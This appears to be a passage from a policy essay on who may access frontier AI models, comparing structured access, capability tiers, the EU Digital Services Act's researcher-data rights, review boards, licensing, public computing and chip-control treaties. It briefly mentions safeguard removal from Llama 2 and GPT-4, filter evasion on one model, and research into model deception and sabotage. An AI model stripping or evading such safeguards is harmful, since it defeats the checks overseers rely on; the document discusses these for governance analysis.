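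Officials lifted, relaxed or reversed most of the restrictions in these cases, usually because someone else had published the information or because affected people protested. This is weak evidence that public bodies restrict too much at first, because successful secrets rarely become well known and nobody can count the weapons programmes that failed because a document stayed classified. The cases are better evidence about procedure. Davida could not answer the order he received because it came without reasons. The NSF insisted on hearing the NSA's objections and so was able to weigh them.

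### What carries over to AI

The government has less power over frontier AI companies than it had over most of these scientists. It can refuse to fund a virus experiment, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't need its grants. NSDD-189 wouldn't cover their unpublished methods either, since it distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary work. Pathogen policy has a similar gap for privately funded research, and officials want a new law to manage the risks. Congress could in theory make some AI knowledge "born classified", which would bind companies but also a student who had the same idea independently.

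Officials tried to stop Morland, Bernstein and Fouchier from publishing. AI companies, by contrast, own their most valuable methods and already keep them secret, so a public body will often need to get information from a company before it can judge anything.

The NSA's review scheme covered a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, in a field the agency knew thoroughly. Wallerstein warned that other sciences lacked these advantages, and AI lacks them too. In 2020 the NeurIPS conference introduced an ethics review and accepted nearly 2,000 papers. Reviewers flagged 13, and the conference rejected four of those on ethical grounds, according to Shevlane. This may mean that few papers were dangerous, or that reviewers could rarely see from a paper how people would use the work.

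Digital copying makes mistakes more harmful. A country with Morland's article still needed factories and skilled engineers, and anyone who wanted to repeat Fouchier's experiment needed a laboratory, but downloaded weights are already a finished product. Digital copying is also a problem for proposals modeled on nuclear treaties, which depend on materials that inspectors can find and count.

Warren had to choose between banning the article and letting the information out for good. Hosted access gives officials another option because the developer can withdraw it. The disparity-of-risk argument is therefore weaker for hosted models, though it still applies fully to open weights.

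Bernstein's argument about speech is harder to make for weights than for source code. The judges stressed that people write source code for others to read, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers could answer that they share weights so others can check their results, since, as Shevlane notes, the best description of a model is the model itself. Ordinary use of a hosted model is even less like publication, so a court might not apply the *Freedman* test to it.

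The test is still a useful standard for new laws. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would satisfy the first requirement, but its restrictions on early court review fit badly with the second. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting the third, because officials would have to persuade a judge before they could stop a model. The secret review framework of 2026 does worse than the voluntary cryptography scheme, which at least had a published procedure and a committee for disputes.

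Slow decisions may be the hardest problem to solve. The ban on Morland's article lasted about six months, the H5N1 board took more than three months to reverse its advice, and Bernstein waited seven years for an appeal ruling that the court soon withdrew. Open-weight models now usually catch up with public closed ones within months. A developer or researcher whose appeal took as long as the H5N1 review might win permission to share something competitors had already released, and after a wait as long as Bernstein's, that would be almost certain.

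## Systems proposed for controlling access

Outsiders who get more access to a frontier model than ordinary customers usually get it through an individual contract with the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the terms are rarely public, and developers can influence when outsiders assess a model, what the assessments cover and whether the results are published. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed more standardized systems, and a few already exist.

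### Structured access

Toby Shevlane set out the best-known system in *Structured access*. The developer hosts the model and applies two kinds of control. One kind limits what people may do with the model, for example by filtering their requests. The other stops people from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. A developer needs both, because anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter.

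Shevlane wanted the system to work for scientists as well as customers. A researcher who studies what happens inside a model could send an experiment to the developer's servers and get the measurements back without receiving the weights. He also raised the idea of a central hub for accessing many developers' models.

In practice, people apply to the developer, which checks who they are, decides what they may do, monitors their use and hears any complaint about a refusal. Shevlane discussed the objection that this gives developers a great deal of power over other people's work.

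Structured access is the most widely tried of these systems, because developers use some form of it for every closed model they offer to the public. Project Glasswing was a strict version. Outsiders can sometimes get past a model's filters, as happened with Fable 5.

Well-connected universities may also get most of the research places. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that universities and companies agree on a standard procedure for granting access. It suggests that the National AI Research Resource, an American public computing programme, could set that procedure.

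Kembery and Reed propose that each developer publish its own access rules in advance. The developer would test a model separately for each kind of access and each group of users, then commit to conditions for granting and revoking access. When they wrote in 2024, OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for choosing those parties. OpenAI now publishes the factors it considers for its cyber programme, though applicants can't hold the company to them.

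A laboratory can also lose access halfway through an experiment, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026. Kembery and colleagues suggest that governments consider how to help people in that position.

### Tiers by capability and purpose

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, September 2026) proposes sorting AI systems into three tiers with different conditions of access. The proposal would take the main decision away from developers.

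| | Tier 1: learning | Tier 2: exploration | Tier 3: frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Education and training | Research, development and experiments | The most capable and consequential work |
| Capability | Deliberately limited | Substantial, but below frontier thresholds | At or near the frontier |
| Who gets access | Anyone, even anonymously | Users who register and prove their identity, with stricter checks for stronger systems | Vetted organisations, for approved purposes |
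| Weights | Open | Open or restricted | Not available for public download |
| Records | None required | Users' identities and usage | Identities, full logs and the system's origins |

An assessor would rate each system on four scales:

- Capability, which the assessor judges from training computation, standard tests and, above all, tests for dangerous abilities.
- Autonomy, from level 0 (the system only answers prompts) to level 4 (it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it runs).
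- The possible consequences in its field, which are greater in biological design or defence than in most others.
- Its declared purpose and demonstrated safety.

Each scale points to a tier, and the highest one applies:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small protein-design model that scored 1 for capability, 1 for autonomy, 3 for consequences and 2 for purpose and safety would belong in Tier 3, because the highest score sets the tier. It would be in that tier even though it is far less capable than a frontier chatbot. The same rule stops a developer from getting lighter treatment for a powerful model by calling it a teaching aid.

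Toh and Jain also describe breadth of access as a number from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). This number may not exceed a limit, which falls as the system's capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and rises with demonstrated safety. The limit reaches zero at a level of capability that they think nobody should build. They give no values for the limit, so regulators would still have to decide how much access to give up for a given reduction in risk.

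The developer would declare the system's purpose and supply evidence of its safety. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would then audit the evidence and certify the tier. Toh and Jain want an international standards body to publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for internet protocols. But the tiers would need to be enforced by law, because a developer that ignored its tier would still have a working product, whereas companies have to follow internet protocols for their products to connect.

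The safety rule might also be stricter than it looks. If people can remove a system's safeguards, the system gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 in computing costs. If safeguards are typically this easy to remove, few open-weight models could stay in Tier 2 on open terms.

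Customers can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too, as researchers did with GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a developer that hosts its model can notice this and end the customer's access.

If regulators applied Tier 3 literally, the many people who use frontier models for homework or email would also have to switch to weaker models, because they are not vetted organisations. Regulators could avoid this by treating a heavily filtered chat service as a separate system in a lower tier, but the rule that the highest score applies makes that hard to justify.

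Nobody has tried the full system. It has no procedure for appealing against an assigned tier or a refusal, so it would fail one of De Mooy's five tests. Toh and Jain accept that weights will sometimes leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway, but they aim to make both rarer.

### A legal right for vetted researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, gives researchers a legal right to some of the data that the largest platforms and search engines hold. Under Article 40(4), they can get data that isn't public. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* describes the procedure:

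1. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base. The researcher's home regulator can also take the application, make a first assessment and pass it on.
2. The regulator in the company's country decides whether the researcher meets the Act's conditions. These include a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, and a project that helps people understand "systemic risks" to society.
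3. If so, the regulator sends the company a reasoned request for the data.
4. The company can ask for changes, for instance to protect trade secrets, and the two sides can use a mediator. It can also challenge the request in court.
5. The researcher gets the data on agreed terms. The regulator monitors compliance and can end access at any time.

Most of these companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most cases. It published guidance in February 2026. When Matheson wrote, the regulator had not yet ordered a company to release data and had reportedly rejected one application.

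Researchers have more experience with Article 40(12), which covers data that is already public. Under this provision, the companies vet applicants themselves. The European Commission found that the social network X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures related to researchers' access.

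Researchers can also go to court in their own country. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data for research before the Hungarian elections. The group had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to sue.

In July the Commission accepted X's promise of free access and faster vetting. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, was cautious about the promise because none of the X applicants in a researchers' tracker had received direct access. X's record is a good reason to let a regulator decide who gets access, as Article 40(4) does.

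Even a successful applicant may get incomplete data. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, reports that the tools that companies gave researchers left out about half of the content people saw on Instagram's Explore feed. An AI developer could cause a similar problem by giving researchers a different version of a model than its customers use.

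On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to get that status. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include giving vetted researchers access to data. If it doesn't comply, it could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

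ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may not help people who want to study the model itself. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) applies the new duties to ChatGPT's search function. The Act also never defines "data" (Annabell, 2026, *Regulating a floating signifier*), and companies prefer a narrow meaning, such as anonymised totals. OpenAI could argue that the calculations inside its model don't count as data. A law that copied the Act's Article 40 for frontier AI would need to name model internals and cover risks such as sabotage by the model.

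### Release review boards

In May 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University proposed a board to review requests for access to models. A developer would announce which models were available and what research it considered most urgent. Researchers would then submit proposals describing their goals, the access they needed and how they would manage ethical and security risks. The board would review each proposal and make a recommendation, but the developer would decide.

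This would let a developer give one team the weights and another only hosted access to the same model. A board that reviewed many proposals could also develop consistent standards, which individual contracts don't provide. But the developer would choose what to offer and could reject any recommendation, though publishing the recommendation would make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing.

No major developer is known to have set up such a board. The nearest precedent is the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, which also left the final decision to the people who held the knowledge. A disputes committee like the NSA's would be a useful addition to the Stanford plan, which gives rejected researchers little recourse except to revise their proposals.

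### Licences for developers

Under a licensing system, the company that builds a model has to apply for a license. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system could develop from simple reporting rules.

A company planning a very large training run would first submit a safety case covering the model's expected abilities, the company's security and its testing plans. Regulators could eventually gain the power to refuse permission, as they can for rocket launches and some biological experiments. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the regulator would decide whether the company could release it. If the results weren't good enough, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

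Governments would enforce the rules by limiting access to chips, so a company that refused oversight couldn't get enough to train a frontier model. Auditors could also check for secret training runs by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that responds late may be busy with unreported work. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating.

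The plan depends on frontier training remaining expensive and easy to detect. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Belfield expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten companies. He acknowledged that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better methods reduced the need for chips, or if companies could spread training across many sites.

Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, which is a form of release licensing. Its rules largely concern the content these services produce. The United States has no general licence, and the closest it has come was the June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

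A company that failed a review could try again after more work, but it would also need a way to appeal the regulator's decision. Licensing wouldn't determine who gets access after release. Belfield wants official testers to have structured access and perhaps the weights, but a licensed company could still refuse access to every university.

### Public computing

Public computing programmes let researchers do some work without a developer's permission. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers American researchers and educators computing time, data, models and tools from government agencies and companies. Applicants submit a project through the NAIRR website, and reviewers judge whether the project is worthwhile and needs the resources. The main option for rejected applicants is to apply again.

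The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. It has since supported more than 800 projects, with help from over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. Senators have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, but the programme still has no permanent status.

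The funding is modest for a national programme. The federal task force that designed NAIRR estimated in 2023 that it would need $2.6 billion over six years. A related NSF programme announced in 2026 offers $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, or about $10 million each. Ten million dollars would buy about 345 H100s at the $29,000 per chip implied by Meta's purchase. But the NSF's share will mainly pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, and regional partners must contribute much of the equipment.

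Even so, a few hundred chips would be a lot for a university. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, which put it among the best-equipped universities in the world. Academics with any access typically had one to eight chips.

That isn't enough to run the largest open-weight models. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a team would need at least 18 H100s just to hold the model (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). A public programme can easily provide 18 chips, but not the hundreds of thousands that a leading company uses, and it can't make that company share a closed model.

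### International bodies

Belfield also proposes two international institutions modelled on nuclear controls. One is an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The AI agency would set standards for frontier training, check that companies and countries followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI.

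Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may export nuclear material only to places that accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would apply the same principle to advanced AI chips:

- Governments would apply, and the agency would check whether they regulated frontier training and kept track of their chips.
- Countries that passed could import the chips in large quantities.
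- A registry would record each chip's owner, and auditors would make random checks. Chips could also have to answer a timed signal, because a late reply would suggest that someone had moved them.
- A country that failed could change its rules and ask for another assessment.

Controlling access to chips has some practical advantages. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, and all are American allies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't buy one large stock and then ignore the rules.

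Belfield acknowledges several problems. Countries outside the agreement would have more reason to smuggle chips, make their own or find methods that need fewer. Some would resent a system that allowed only certain countries to have advanced chips. Belfield thought China would probably stay out at first, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Once someone publishes a model's weights, a country can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it.

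Neither institution exists, but parts of both do. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and ten countries and the EU agreed in 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. Further progress could be slow, since the IAEA didn't have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, 13 years after its founding.

### Two requests for access

A university team might want to find out whether a frontier model can tell when it is deceiving people. The team would need to record the model's internal calculations while it answers and change them to see what happens, because reading the answers isn't enough. A start-up in Brazil might want an unpublished training method that lets an American developer build better models with the same number of chips.

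| System | University team | Start-up | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Possible, if the developer agrees to run the experiments | Can use the model, but doesn't get the method | Yes, widely, though deep access is rare |
| Three tiers | Probably, as vetted researchers in Tier 3 | No, because the tiers cover models and agents | No |
| Article 40 | Uncertain, because model internals may not count as data | No, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests | Yes, for social media. ChatGPT's extra duties start in January 2027 |
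| Release review board | Good chance of a favourable recommendation, but the developer decides | Only if the developer offers the method | Not by any major developer, as far as is known |
| Developer licences | No right of access, though official testers may get it | No | In China, for public services |
| Public computing | Yes for open-weight models, no for closed ones | No, and NAIRR is for American institutions | Yes, as a pilot since 2024 |
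| International bodies | No direct route | No, though Brazil might get chips and training | Only in parts |

The university team has several options, but none guarantees access to the best closed models. Its safest plan is to apply for public computing and start with an open-weight model, which it can inspect and alter without asking anyone. It could then ask a developer to repeat the most important experiments on a closed model. Asking for only those experiments would make the request easier to judge.

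A legal right to access would be more useful to the team than a developer's goodwill, especially if the results were unflattering. Article 40 requires vetted researchers to make their results public free of charge, whereas a developer that grants access by contract can insist on approving the paper first.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes another way to protect a developer's secrets. A few members of an audit team could examine the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The university team could work the same way. Its members would need to agree in advance which findings they could publish, or the confidentiality agreement might prevent them from reporting the deception they came to study.

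Under all of the systems, the start-up gets the method only if the developer chooses to offer it. This is mostly because the systems control models, data or chips, and few of them deal with methods at all. Toh and Jain mention training recipes only for Tier 1, where they want developers to publish them if feasible. Belfield suggests inspecting only randomly chosen chips so that companies don't lose trade secrets, so inspectors wouldn't see the methods either.

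It is also harder to attach conditions to sharing methods, because nobody can take a method back once it is shared. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane explains that researchers who publish at an AI conference give up control over how others use their ideas and can only ask for a citation.

A few proposals do let outsiders see training methods. Reviewers under Navaie's disclosure ladder could examine training settings to check a safety claim, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving auditors access to training processes. But this access is for judging the developer's work, and a reviewer who passed a method to the start-up would be breaking confidentiality.

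The start-up would therefore have to buy a licence to the method, hire someone who knows it or wait for another laboratory to publish something similar. As a compromise, the developer could use its own servers to apply the method to the start-up's data, and let the start-up use the resulting model there. The start-up would get a better model for its customers without learning how to make the next one, and the developer could still cut off access later.
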